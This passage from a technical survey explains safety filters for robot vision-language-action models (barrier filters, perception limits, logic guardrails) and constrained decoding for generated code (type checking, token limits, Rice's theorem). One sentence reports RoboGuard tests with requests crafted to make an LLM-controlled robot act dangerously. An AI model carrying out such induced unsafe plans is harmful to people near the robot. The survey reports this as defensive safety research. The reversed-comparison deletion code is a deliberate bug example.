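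Octo and π0 are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts that modern models of this kind share. An image encoder turns the pictures into lists of numbers. A language model combines these with the instruction and, in some systems, with the robot's joint angles. An action decoder produces the commands, often several at once. Most of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations.

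A barrier filter cannot use camera images directly, because the barrier condition depends on the distance between the gripper and an obstacle, and an image contains only color values. The filter also needs information about which objects are obstacles. If the instruction is to pick up a bowl, a filter that keeps the gripper away from every object would prevent it from reaching the bowl.

### The AEGIS layer

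Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a layer called AEGIS that supplies the missing geometry and works with a finished model. It has five steps:

1. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A detector finds this object in the image and draws a box around it.
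3. Depth measurements turn the pixels in the box into points in space. The program combines two views, discards the 20% of points farthest from the center and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points. A second ellipsoid, with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, represents the gripper.
5. Before each movement, a quadratic program makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the barrier condition for the two ellipsoids.

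Naming and finding the obstacle are learned steps, and only the last step has a proof. According to the theorem, the gripper never touches the obstacle if the layer assesses the scene accurately and each ellipsoid fully encloses the real object. Discarding a fifth of the points can leave part of the object outside its ellipsoid. AEGIS uses a barrier rate of 10 per second, so at a gap of 2 cm the gripper may still approach at 0.2 m/s. If a bottle sticks out 2 cm beyond its ellipsoid, the gripper can hit it at that speed while still satisfying the filter's condition.

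Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they made by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tasks. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each version has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600. They used the model π0.5, a successor to π0, and tested it with and without commands that rotate the gripper.

| Commands | Layer | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
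|---|---|---|---|
| Without rotation | None | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Without rotation | AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| With rotation | None | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| With rotation | AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The layer raised task success because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles, which then blocked the target. But on long tasks with rotation, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can move the arm into positions that were rare in training, where the model behaves erratically.

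The AEGIS paper attributes the remaining collisions mainly to perception errors, in which the layer named the wrong object, located it inaccurately or discarded too many points. AEGIS protects only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit something.

### Reading the target from the model's own attention

AEGIS fits an ellipsoid to the obstacle only once, at the start, so the ellipsoid is soon out of date if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called KNOWS, which identifies the target instead of the obstacle and treats every other object as something to avoid.

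The filter identifies the target using the vision-language-action model's own attention heads, which compute how much weight each part of the input receives in the next calculation. Park and colleagues recorded all the heads of π0.5 during four episodes and picked the one that gave the most weight to the object the arm was heading for. Reading this head takes 0.8 milliseconds. A separate network outlines the objects in every image and updates their positions, which brings the filter's total time to 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available in a loop that runs 20 times per second.

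The experiment added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a filter that received one obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated it. The table shows averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks. A safe success is a task completed without a collision.

| Filter | Still obstacles: collisions | Still obstacles: safe successes | Moving obstacles: collisions | Moving obstacles: safe successes |
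|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 16% | 76% | 21% |
| Fixed obstacle | 21% | 59% | 71% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 57% | 27% | 56% |

With moving obstacles, the fixed filter was hardly better than none, while KNOWS did as well as with still ones.

The outlines and the choice of target are both learned. If the attention head picks the wrong object, the filter leaves that object unprotected and keeps the gripper away from the real target. When two objects score almost equally, KNOWS treats both as obstacles. It stops the arm if the quadratic program has no solution. The barrier covers only the gripper, and Park and colleagues describe it as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

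### Correcting a movement while the network generates it

Filters like AEGIS correct one command at a time, so they can intervene late. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from the edge of a safety zone and the model plans ten actions that would each move it 1.5 cm closer. If the barrier condition lets the gap shrink by at most 90% per action, a filter that looks one action ahead changes nothing until the seventh action, when the gap is only 1 cm.

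*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that corrects the actions earlier, while π0.5 is still generating them. π0.5 generates actions by flow matching, starting from random numbers and refining them into a series of ten actions over ten rounds. After each round, a program predicts the gripper's next ten positions and makes the smallest change to the actions that satisfies the barrier condition at all ten positions. The next round starts from the corrected actions, so the network can adapt the rest of the movement to them.

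On SafeLIBERO without rotation, English and colleagues' method avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks, compared with 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. But it took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras, and this alone could explain the difference in collisions. It is less likely to explain the results on long tasks, where the two methods avoided collisions about equally often (82.5% and 79.6%), but English and colleagues' method completed 76.8% of tasks and AEGIS only 43.8%.

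In this method, the network proposes the movement and an ordinary optimization program corrects it. English and colleagues prove no theorem about the combination. The program makes its last correction after the network's last round, so if it finds a solution, all ten predicted positions satisfy the condition as the program calculates it. However, the program uses an approximate distance, which it measures from the point where a line to the obstacle's center leaves the gripper's ellipsoid instead of from the nearest point. For an obstacle whose center is 10 cm from the gripper's center along each of the ellipsoid's first two axes, this overstates the gap by about 7 mm, most of the 1 cm safety margin. In one task with an obstacle near the target, the method avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS.

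### Protecting the whole arm

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) protect the whole arm and any object it holds. Depth sensors mark the occupied cells of a three-dimensional grid, so their filter does not need to name the obstacles. The program solves Poisson's equation on this grid to get a barrier function that is zero on every obstacle surface and positive in free space. In one dimension, with walls at 0 and 1 m, a solution is h = x(1 − x), which is 0.25 in the middle and 0.09 10 cm from either wall.

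The filter applies the barrier condition to hundreds of points on the arm's surface and thickens every obstacle to account for the gaps between points. When the arm picks up an object, the filter adds points around it. The proof covers the arm and the held object if the grid contains every obstacle, the object stays within its assumed bounds and the arm follows its velocity commands closely. In the hardware version, a learned detector marks the objects the arm is allowed to touch.

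The filter raised the share of SafeLIBERO episodes without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. AEGIS, which received the correct name of the obstacle, reached 73.0% in the same test. But AEGIS completed more tasks, 68.1% against 55.5%, so the share of tasks completed without a collision was similar, at 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for the new filter. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that no camera saw, objects that slipped in the gripper and inaccurate contact physics in the simulator.

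The filter also ran on a real Franka arm that moved a banana to a bowl among other objects. In two consecutive successful runs, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the arm's way, and the barrier value stayed positive throughout.

### Learning the barrier from images

Some failures are hard to describe with distances and shapes. When a robot lifts an open bag of candy, for example, the way the bag folds affects whether the candy spills. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) learn the barrier from camera images instead.

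LatentCBF uses three learned parts. The first compresses the images into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change those numbers. The second is trained on labeled images to output a positive number for safe states and a negative one for failures. The third estimates how low this output will later fall even if the robot acts as safely as possible, which is a learned version of the Hamilton-Jacobi value described earlier. The filter samples thousands of actions and, among those that satisfy the barrier condition, picks the one closest to the original command.

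A network trained only to separate safe from failed images tends to jump from one output to the other, so the filter gets little warning before a failure. Nakamura and colleagues therefore added a training term that keeps the slope of the output moderate.

They tested the filter on a real arm with 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Candy spilled | Arm stalled | Bag lifted safely |
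|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to a safe controller near failure | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the slope term | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Nakamura and colleagues state that the learned parts rule out formal safety guarantees. The evidence for the filter is therefore statistical, and 60 trials without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the approach to written conditions such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". It also uses camera images without measured object positions.

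### What a proof is worth when perception can fail

Unlike LatentCBF, AEGIS comes with a theorem, but the theorem may make less difference than it seems to because its guarantee depends on perception. It applies only if the ellipsoid encloses the obstacle. If the detector misses one obstacle in twenty, the theorem cannot rule out a collision in those cases, however well the quadratic program works.

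Even a narrow proof removes a class of failures. Without a filter, a model can detect a glass correctly and still make the robot knock it over. With a valid barrier condition, this can happen only if one of the proof's premises fails, and engineers can test the premises separately. If they know that position estimates are off by at most 2 cm, they can enlarge every ellipsoid by 2 cm and keep the guarantee, but no margin protects an object that the detector misses entirely.

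Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, measured how perception affects a safety filter that extends AEGIS with five ellipsoids covering the gripper, wrist and forearm. On SafeLIBERO, the unfiltered model had collisions in 83% of episodes. The filter reduced this to 25% with camera-based perception and to 14% with the obstacle's exact shape and position, so perception errors explain only some of the remaining collisions.

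Other premises of the guarantee failed. The elbow and upper arm had no ellipsoids, the filter only approximated how the arm's links would move, and the arm held each command for 50 milliseconds. When the quadratic program had no solution, the arm carried out the unfiltered command. Agarwal and Raghunathan therefore treat the reduction in collisions as an empirical result, not a guarantee.

Averages can also hide systematic errors. In a test with moving obstacles, the vision-language model gave the same wrong name in 6 of 624 episodes, and the filter protected a different object. The collision rate was still 22.4%, the same as when the detector received the correct names.

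In a test on a real arm, a person moved the obstacle by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without the filter. It completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without.

### "Do not carry the knife toward the child"

All the filters described so far, except those with learned barriers, enforce geometric conditions, which concern only positions and shapes. The filter of Wilkinson and colleagues keeps a banana from touching a cup, and it would keep a held knife from touching a child in the same way. The instruction "do not carry the knife toward the child" is stricter because it also forbids moving the knife closer. It would not apply to a banana, so it is a semantic condition, meaning one that depends on what the objects are.

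A designer can enforce an instruction such as "keep the knife away from the child" only after turning it into geometry. Suppose the knife is at the origin and the child is 2 m away along the positive first axis. One reading is that the knife must not move toward the child, so the first component of its velocity must not be positive. This is a single linear limit, so a constraint layer can enforce it exactly by changing a commanded velocity of (0.3, 0.4) m/s to (0, 0.4) m/s.

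A rule against moving the knife closer to the child still allows the robot to turn the blade toward the child. It also prevents the robot from putting the knife away if the child is standing next to the knife drawer. The instruction could instead mean that the knife must stay at least 1 m from the child, but then the robot may carry it from 3 m away to 1 m away, which the instruction seems to forbid. A designer could prove that a robot obeys either rule, but neither fully captures what the speaker meant.

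Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, use a language model to choose the geometric constraints. The model receives a description of the scene, the object in the gripper and, one at a time, the other objects, and responds in a fixed format. For a cup of water and a laptop, it outputs that the cup must not be above the laptop, the arm should approach the laptop cautiously, and the gripper must not rotate freely. The program turns "above" into a forbidden region that extends upward from the laptop, and a barrier function keeps the gripper out of it.

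"Caution" lowers the barrier rate. If the rate falls from 2 to 0.5 per second, a gripper 0.4 m from a forbidden region may approach it at no more than 0.2 m/s, instead of 0.8. Brunke and colleagues give holding a knife as an example that calls for caution, so with the knife and the child, their system might create a forbidden region around the child and slow the gripper's approach. This would be sensible, but the robot could still carry the knife toward the child.

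The proof covers only the regions that the program creates. If the language model does not list the child as a hazard, the program creates no region around the child for the filter to enforce. Labels can also be wrong, because the system gives each object the closest match from a fixed list of categories.

Training the model itself to recognize such hazards has not solved the problem either. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark of physical and semantic safety, reports that more varied training data made vision-language-action models safer but did not eliminate their semantic errors.

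### Translating rules into logic

Some rules concern the order of events instead of a region. Linear temporal logic can express them exactly, because it adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The knife rule could be written as "always, if the robot is holding the knife, it is not in the room with the child".

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, use a language model to write such formulas. Their system, RoboGuard, checks the plans of robots controlled by another language model. The designer writes general rules such as "do not harm humans", and the robot supplies a map of places and objects. The model that writes the formulas never receives the user's requests. It applies each rule to the current map and writes a formula. An ordinary program then converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of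 permitted sequences, and runs the robot's plan through it. If the plan violates the formula, the program replaces the plan with one that complies.

In tests with requests designed to make the robot behave dangerously, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%. Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always meets the formula's definition of safety. They add that real safety depends on whether the formula matches what the designer meant.

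A small translation error can defeat the rule. Suppose the child is in the playroom and the plan is to pick up the knife in the kitchen, carry it to the playroom and bring it back. The correct formula, "always, the knife is not in the playroom", rules this plan out. If the language model writes "eventually" instead of "always", the knife only has to be outside the playroom at some point, so the plan passes. The program checks both formulas correctly. An outdated map has a similar effect. If the child has moved to the hallway, even the correct formula allows the robot to carry the knife through the hallway.

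If a rule is translated into the wrong formula, the guarantee covers the formula but not the rule. A person who can read the formula may notice the mistake before the robot moves, which is harder when the condition is encoded in a network's weights. Limits that do not depend on the translation, such as joint ranges, still hold if their own assumptions do. These limits may keep the arm from hitting the wall, but they do not prevent the robot from taking the knife to the playroom.

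Several systems try to reduce translation errors by giving the language model less freedom. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) breaks the translation into questions with predefined answers, which also reduces computation enough for it to run on the robot. *From Words to Safety* (2025) has a language model fill in predefined templates, and a filter then enforces the result on a moving robot. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), the language model can only call functions with a fixed format. The program rejects malformed calls, then checks each planned movement for collisions with perceived objects.

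Other systems apply the rules while the robot is working. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) describes one called Safety Chip, which translates written rules into temporal logic and blocks actions that would break them.

Fixed formats can rule out formulas that make no sense, but a well-formed formula can still be the wrong one. If the language model writes "chair" where the rule has "child", the formula is still valid, but the robot will reliably keep the knife away from the chair and not necessarily from the child.

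## Generated code: enforcing syntax and types

A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, rejects a whole file over one missing bracket. Its rules are much easier to enforce than a rule about knives and children, because they already exist in exact form and concern only the text, which a computer can read without cameras or measurement errors.

### One token at a time

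A language model writes text in tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. An ordinary program called the decoder draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. This repeats until the decoder draws an end token. The process resembles a control loop in which the text so far is the state and the next token is the action.

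Constrained decoding adds a checker to this loop. Before the decoder appends a token, it blocks every token that no valid program could contain at that point by setting its probability to zero, then rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser as the checker. The parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that a grammar allows next.

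*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses a small grammar as an example. An expression is 0 or 1, optionally followed by a plus sign and another expression. After "0+", only 0 and 1 are allowed. If the model assigns 30% probability to 0, 20% to 1 and 50% to a second plus sign, the decoder blocks the plus sign and draws 0 with 60% probability and 1 with 40%. After "0+1", it allows only a plus sign or the end token.

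The empty text can be completed into a valid program, and every allowed token keeps the text completable. The decoder allows the end token only when the program is complete, so any output that reaches the end token is a valid program, whatever the network's weights are. There is also no model mismatch, because appending a token always has exactly the expected effect.

A model's tokens rarely match the symbols of a grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes the operator `bvand` in pieces, starting with "b" and "v". The checker must then track all three operators that begin with "bv". *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) computes in advance which sequences of grammar symbols each token can belong to, so the decoder can quickly find the allowed tokens.

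### Can this program still be completed?

Enforcing grammar prevents only a small share of compile errors. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) studied six models writing TypeScript, a common language for web programs. On average, only 6% of compile errors were syntax errors, and the other 94% came from code that broke typing rules. These rules determine which operations accept which types of value, such as numbers or strings of text.

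The checker has to determine whether some continuation would make an unfinished program valid. An ordinary compiler cannot serve as the checker because it rejects almost every unfinished program, even one missing only its last bracket.

In an example from the paper, the unfinished program ends in `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` requires a string, but `num` is a number. One model continued with `, 10)`, which is syntactically correct but does not compile. The continuation `.toString()` compiles because it converts the number to a string.

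The checker finds this out by searching a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. From "number", the operation `toString` leads to a function that returns a string, and calling that function leads to "string". The required type is reachable, so the checker accepts `num` as the start of the argument. It then blocks the comma, which would end the argument too early, and allows the dot.

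Some operations produce ever more complicated function types, so the search would never end if it tried them all. Mündler and colleagues make the search skip the most complicated types. Every path it finds is real, but it can miss a path and block a valid program. *ChopChop* (2025), a general framework for such checkers, defines constrained decoding as sound if every output obeys the constraint, and complete if every output that obeys the constraint remains possible. The TypeScript checker is designed to be sound but is not complete. It also leaves out some language features, such as calls to functions defined later in the program.

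Checking the whole vocabulary at every step exceeded a five-minute limit on every task. The decoder therefore draws one token, checks only that token, and draws again if it fails. In a test with the smallest model, the first draw was valid 99.4% of the time. Generating a program took 39% longer on one benchmark and 52% longer on the other.

### Compile errors and correct answers

The two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short programming tasks with tests that check whether a program works. The six models had between 2 and 34 billion weights and together wrote 6,120 programs from task descriptions.

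| Decoding | Programs that did not compile | Passed the tests, HumanEval | Passed the tests, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 540 | 57% | 60% |
| Perfect syntax (estimate) | 492 | – | – |
| Type-constrained | 211 | 59% | 62% |

Type constraints removed about 60% of the compile errors, but the share of working programs rose by only about two percentage points. Most programs already compiled, and many of the repaired ones still gave wrong answers. The remaining compile errors came from programs the model never finished. In one case, the checker kept a model from using a nonexistent function, and the model then added one function call after another until it ran out of time.

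The test's design also favored the constraints. Because the checker does not cover all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and used constraints only to regenerate the ones that failed. The test therefore cannot detect any harm the checker would do to programs that compile without it.

In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same six models but left the checker on for every program. The table shows HumanEval results for four of the models at the lowest randomness setting.

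| Model | Compiled, unconstrained | Compiled, constrained | Passed the tests, unconstrained | Passed the tests, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 91.8% | 90.7% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 98.3% | 94.6% | 70.4% | 67.6% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 92.6% | 94.9% | 50.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.1% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

With the checker always on, all four models wrote fewer working programs, and three wrote fewer programs that compiled. Biagiola and colleagues attribute this to the checker's incompleteness. In one task, a model's natural solution would have called a function `isPalindrome` and defined it further down, which TypeScript permits but the checker does not. The checker blocked the rest of the name after the letters `is`, so the model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program passed the type check but gave wrong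 answers. The checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without constraints.

Training the model with the checker reduced the drop in success rate caused by the constraints, much as training with a constraint layer helps a robot's controller. When Biagiola and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 32B for programs that the checker accepts, its success rate under the constraints rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without them.

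They then tested a complete grammar for TOML, a simple format for settings files. The share of files that exactly matched the reference solution rose from 31.3% to 48.1% for Gemma 2 2B and from 40.3% to 41.3% for Qwen2.5 32B. It stayed at 62.5% for the newer Qwen3-Coder-Next, which rarely made syntax errors even without the grammar. But when the grammar no longer allowed a space before the equals sign, which has no effect on a file's meaning, that model's score fell to 1.9%, mostly because it ran out of time. The model had such a strong tendency to write the space that it could not recover when the grammar blocked it.

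### Compiler messages instead of blocked tokens

Rust has much stricter rules than TypeScript, and the compiler code that checks them is over 600,000 lines long. A complete checker for unfinished Rust programs would have to reproduce most of that code. Constrained decoding also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies usually do not release for their strongest models.

Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, avoid both problems by giving the model error messages while it writes. Their program fills the gaps in the unfinished code with placeholders that fit any type, then runs the ordinary compiler on the result. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message and starts again. The researchers proved that, for a small language similar to Rust, this method never rejects a program that could still be completed, and they argue informally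 that the same is true for Rust itself. But the method can miss errors, so it does not guarantee that the final program compiles.

Seven models were given two tasks: translating C code into Rust and using library functions that had recently changed. Without feedback, an average of 65.9% of programs failed to compile. Feedback after each finished attempt reduced this to 20.7%, and adding feedback during writing reduced it to 13.1%. On the translation task, Claude Opus 4.8 ended with only 2.6% of its programs failing to compile, but 62.3% passed the tests, so about 35% compiled but failed the tests.

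### Dead ends when tokens run out

The proof for constrained decoding assumes that the model can generate as many tokens as it needs, but real decoders stop after a fixed number. Suppose three tokens are left, two brackets are open, and closing each one takes a token. If the model opens a third, it has only two tokens left to close three brackets, so it cannot finish with valid code. The checker still allows the third bracket because a longer text could close them all. Under a token limit, constrained decoding therefore lacks recursive feasibility, like a joint controller that checks only the next position.

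The remedy is also similar. For each state, the decoder needs the smallest number of tokens that would complete the program, which corresponds to the joint's stopping distance. It then allows a token only if enough tokens would remain to complete the program. In the example, the decoder blocks the third bracket.

*Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) proves that this rule always produces a valid output if one fits within the limit, and that it blocks only tokens after which no valid output would fit. On the data formats tested, the rule had no effect until the last 17 to 38 tokens. That number depends on the format. In *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), which covers notations for sentence meaning, closing an unfinished text took at most 8 tokens in one notation and up to 40 in another.

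Brackets can be nested to any depth, so a program cannot list every state in advance. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) compute the distances up to a chosen depth and work out missing ones during generation. They tested three models on 100 JSON tasks with a limit of 120 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B produced valid JSON in 64% of cases without constraints and in 88% to 96% with existing constrained decoders. With their decoder, all three models reached 100%.

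Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens barely helped the existing decoders match the required structure, because nothing made the model stop opening new brackets. The new decoder took about 4 seconds per output, compared with 1.6 for the fastest existing one. Preparing it for SQL, a language for database queries, took 3 hours and 40 minutes, but this is needed only once per grammar.

### Valid programs with the wrong probabilities

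Blocking tokens one at a time also changes which valid programs the model tends to write. Suppose the model starts with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, but all of those after B are. Both starts can lead to a valid program, so the decoder blocks neither and still picks A 90% of the time.

If the model instead wrote freely and someone kept only the valid programs, 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9% of all attempts would be valid and start with A, and 0.1 × 1 = 10% would be valid and start with B. The correct probability of A is therefore 0.9/10.9, or about 8%. After choosing A, the decoder has to steer the model into continuations it would almost never write. This happened in the `isNaN` program, where the checker accepted `is` and then blocked what the model was about to write.

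*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives a general formula in which the correct probability of a token is proportional to the model's own probability for that token times the chance that the model, continuing from it without constraints, would finish with a valid text. Blocking tokens, usually called masking, treats this chance as 1 for every allowed token. According to *GrammarRL* (2026), computing the chance exactly is generally impractical.

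The distortion may explain why masking sometimes makes answers worse. In a test by Collura and colleagues, a masking decoder raised the share of valid SQL queries by Llama 3.2 3B from 96.2% to 98.1%, but the share that returned the right result fell from 46.3% to 39.6%. The token limit may also have contributed to the drop.

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid outputs. It gives exactly the right probabilities, but in the example with A and B it needs about nine attempts per valid program. Parys and colleagues note that in many structured tasks fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. Their method, CARS, also gives exact probabilities, but it records every dead end it finds and excludes it from later attempts. When models wrote test files for a database program, CARS still rejected 70% to 95% of attempts after 100 samples. An older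 exact method sometimes rejected more than 99% even after 1,000 samples.

Other methods approach the right probabilities gradually. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) starts from a valid output, cuts it off at some point, generates a new ending with a masking decoder, and repeats this many times. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) generates several texts in parallel and shifts computation toward the more promising ones. In the JSON test with Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder of this kind with five parallel texts took 5.6 seconds per output, versus 1.7 seconds for the model alone.

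Özgü and colleagues estimate the missing factor instead. They generate 1,000 texts from the model without constraints, record which ones are valid, and train a small predictor called SHIM on the parser's state and the next token. SHIM changes only the probabilities of allowed tokens, so the output still follows the grammar. The table shows averages over 14 small grammars. The gap is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when a decoder's probabilities are exactly right.

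| Decoder | Gap | Time per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.16 | 3.0 s |
| Repeated sampling (ASAp) | 0.35 | 16.6 s |
| SHIM, simplest version with all inputs | 0.04 | 2.5 s |

ASAp learns from its own samples and would improve with more of them, but Özgü and colleagues limited it to 100 samples per grammar because of the computation required. SHIM was less reliable on SQL, where plain masking came closer to the right probabilities on one of four queries.

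### A valid program that deletes the wrong files

Suppose a user asks for a program that deletes log files more than 30 days old, and the model writes:

```typescript
for (const file of files) {
  if (file.ageInDays < 30) {
    deleteFile(file.path);
  }
}
```

The comparison is reversed, so the program deletes a 2-day-old file and keeps a 45-day-old one. It still compiles, because `<` and `>` both compare two numbers and return true or false, and `deleteFile` receives a string as required.

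Some newer checkers enforce more than types. *AGDecode* (2026), for example, allows a division only if the checker can establish that the divisor is not zero. That rule would not help here because the program contains no division. To block the `<`, a checker would need a written rule about which files the program may delete.

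## Generated code: why correct behaviour is harder to enforce

The layer that keeps a robot's elbow between 0 and 150 degrees works because four conditions hold. Someone has written down the feasible set, a quick test can check whether a command is in it, the layer can turn any raw output into an allowed command, and a model predicts what the command will do. The table compares the elbow with the log-cleaning program from the previous section, which should have deleted log files more than 30 days old but deleted the recent ones instead.

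| Premise | Elbow command | Log-cleaning program |
|---|---|---|
| A written feasible set | 0 to 150 degrees | One English sentence that leaves cases open |
| A quick membership test | Two comparisons | None that works for every program |
| An allowed output within reach | The nearer end of the range | The closest allowed text may be a useless program |
| A model of the effects | Approximate equations of motor and arm | Exact rules for the language, but not for its surroundings |

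The user's request is less exact than the elbow's range, which the manufacturer prints in a data sheet. A file's age could count from its creation or its last change, and the user may or may not want to delete an old log that another program is still writing to. Each interpretation gives a different feasible set.

A program's effects are easier to predict than a motor's because the rules of a programming language can define the result of every instruction exactly, while equations for a motor are always approximate. But the effect of `deleteFile` also depends on the disk, the user's permissions and what other programs are doing with the same file, so model mismatch can affect software too.

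### Rice's theorem

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no membership test can exist for program behaviour in general, so a faster computer would not provide one. His theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it ever produces an output. Unless every program has such a property or none does, no program can correctly decide for all programs whether they have it.

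The proof builds on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no program H can determine, for every program A and input w, whether A eventually stops on w. If H existed, someone could write a program D that takes a program's text as input and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, which is a contradiction.

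Now suppose a program C could decide whether any given program reads a list of files and outputs exactly those more than 30 days old. Some program G does this correctly. For any A and w, it is easy to write a program B with two steps:

1. Run A on w and ignore the result.
2. Run G on the list of files.

If A stops on w, B reaches the second step and behaves exactly like G, so it is correct. If A runs forever, B never outputs anything, so it is incorrect. C's answer about B would therefore reveal whether A stops on w, which is impossible. The same argument works for any non-trivial property that a program running forever lacks. If a program running forever has the property, it works with a G that lacks it.

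The theorem rules out only a test that always answers and is never wrong. A particular program can still be proved correct, and a checker may answer "don't know". The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a checker could in principle go through them one by one. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, so even a decidable problem can be too hard in practice. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) reports a proof that simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own behavior are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

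Bracket matching is a property of a program's text, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it, and constrained decoding can enforce it. Type rules also concern the text. They rule out some kinds of bad behavior, but they also reject some harmless programs, such as one with a type error in a branch that never runs.

Even with a perfect test for finished programs, a decoder could rarely determine which token to block. Suppose a program should delete only old files, and the model writes `if (file.ageInDays < 30) {`. The program can still turn out correct, because the model could write `continue;` to skip the recent files and then test the remaining ones properly. The program becomes hard to fix only when the model writes the call to `deleteFile` inside that branch, several tokens after the mistake.

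### The nearest correct program

Projection works for the elbow because nearby angles have similar effects, so moving a command from 153 to 150 degrees changes little. In general, no useful measure of distance between programs ensures that nearby programs behave similarly.

One way to measure how close a corrected program is to the draft is to count the characters that differ. Suppose the draft deletes files when `age < 30`, but the rule is that the program must never delete a file that is 30 days old or younger. Replacing `<` with `>` gives the program the user wanted. Removing the 3 from `30` gives a program that deletes nothing, because no file has a negative age. Both programs satisfy the rule and differ from the draft by one character, so they are equally close to it by this measure.

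Another way to measure the distance between two programs is the share of inputs on which they behave differently. If the specification allows exactly one result for each input, all correct programs behave identically, so they are all equally far from the draft. Any correct program is then a nearest one, and finding it means solving the original task without help from the draft.

A person who repairs a program guesses what its author was trying to do, rather than looking for the smallest change in either sense. Neither the program's text nor a distance measure contains that information.

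### A proof with every program

A generator can avoid both problems if it doesn't have to judge or repair every possible program. It can ask the model for a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, then discard the program if a computer check of the proof fails. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models well, because it doesn't matter if they make up nonsense when the checker rejects every invalid proof and makes them try again.

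The procedure is compatible with Rice's theorem because the validity of a proof is a property of its text. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so the check always ends with an answer. The model may fail to find a proof for a correct program, in which case the generator rejects the program. But an incorrect program never gets through if the checker works and the specification is right.

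Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In Dafny, the choice of files to delete could look like this, with each file represented by its position in a list of ages:

```dafny
method FilesToDelete(ages: seq<int>) returns (chosen: set<int>)
  ensures forall i :: i in chosen <==> 0 <= i < |ages| && ages[i] > 30
{
  chosen := {};
  for k := 0 to |ages|
    invariant forall i :: i in chosen <==> 0 <= i < k && ages[i] > 30
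  {
    if ages[k] > 30 { chosen := chosen + {k}; }
  }
}
```

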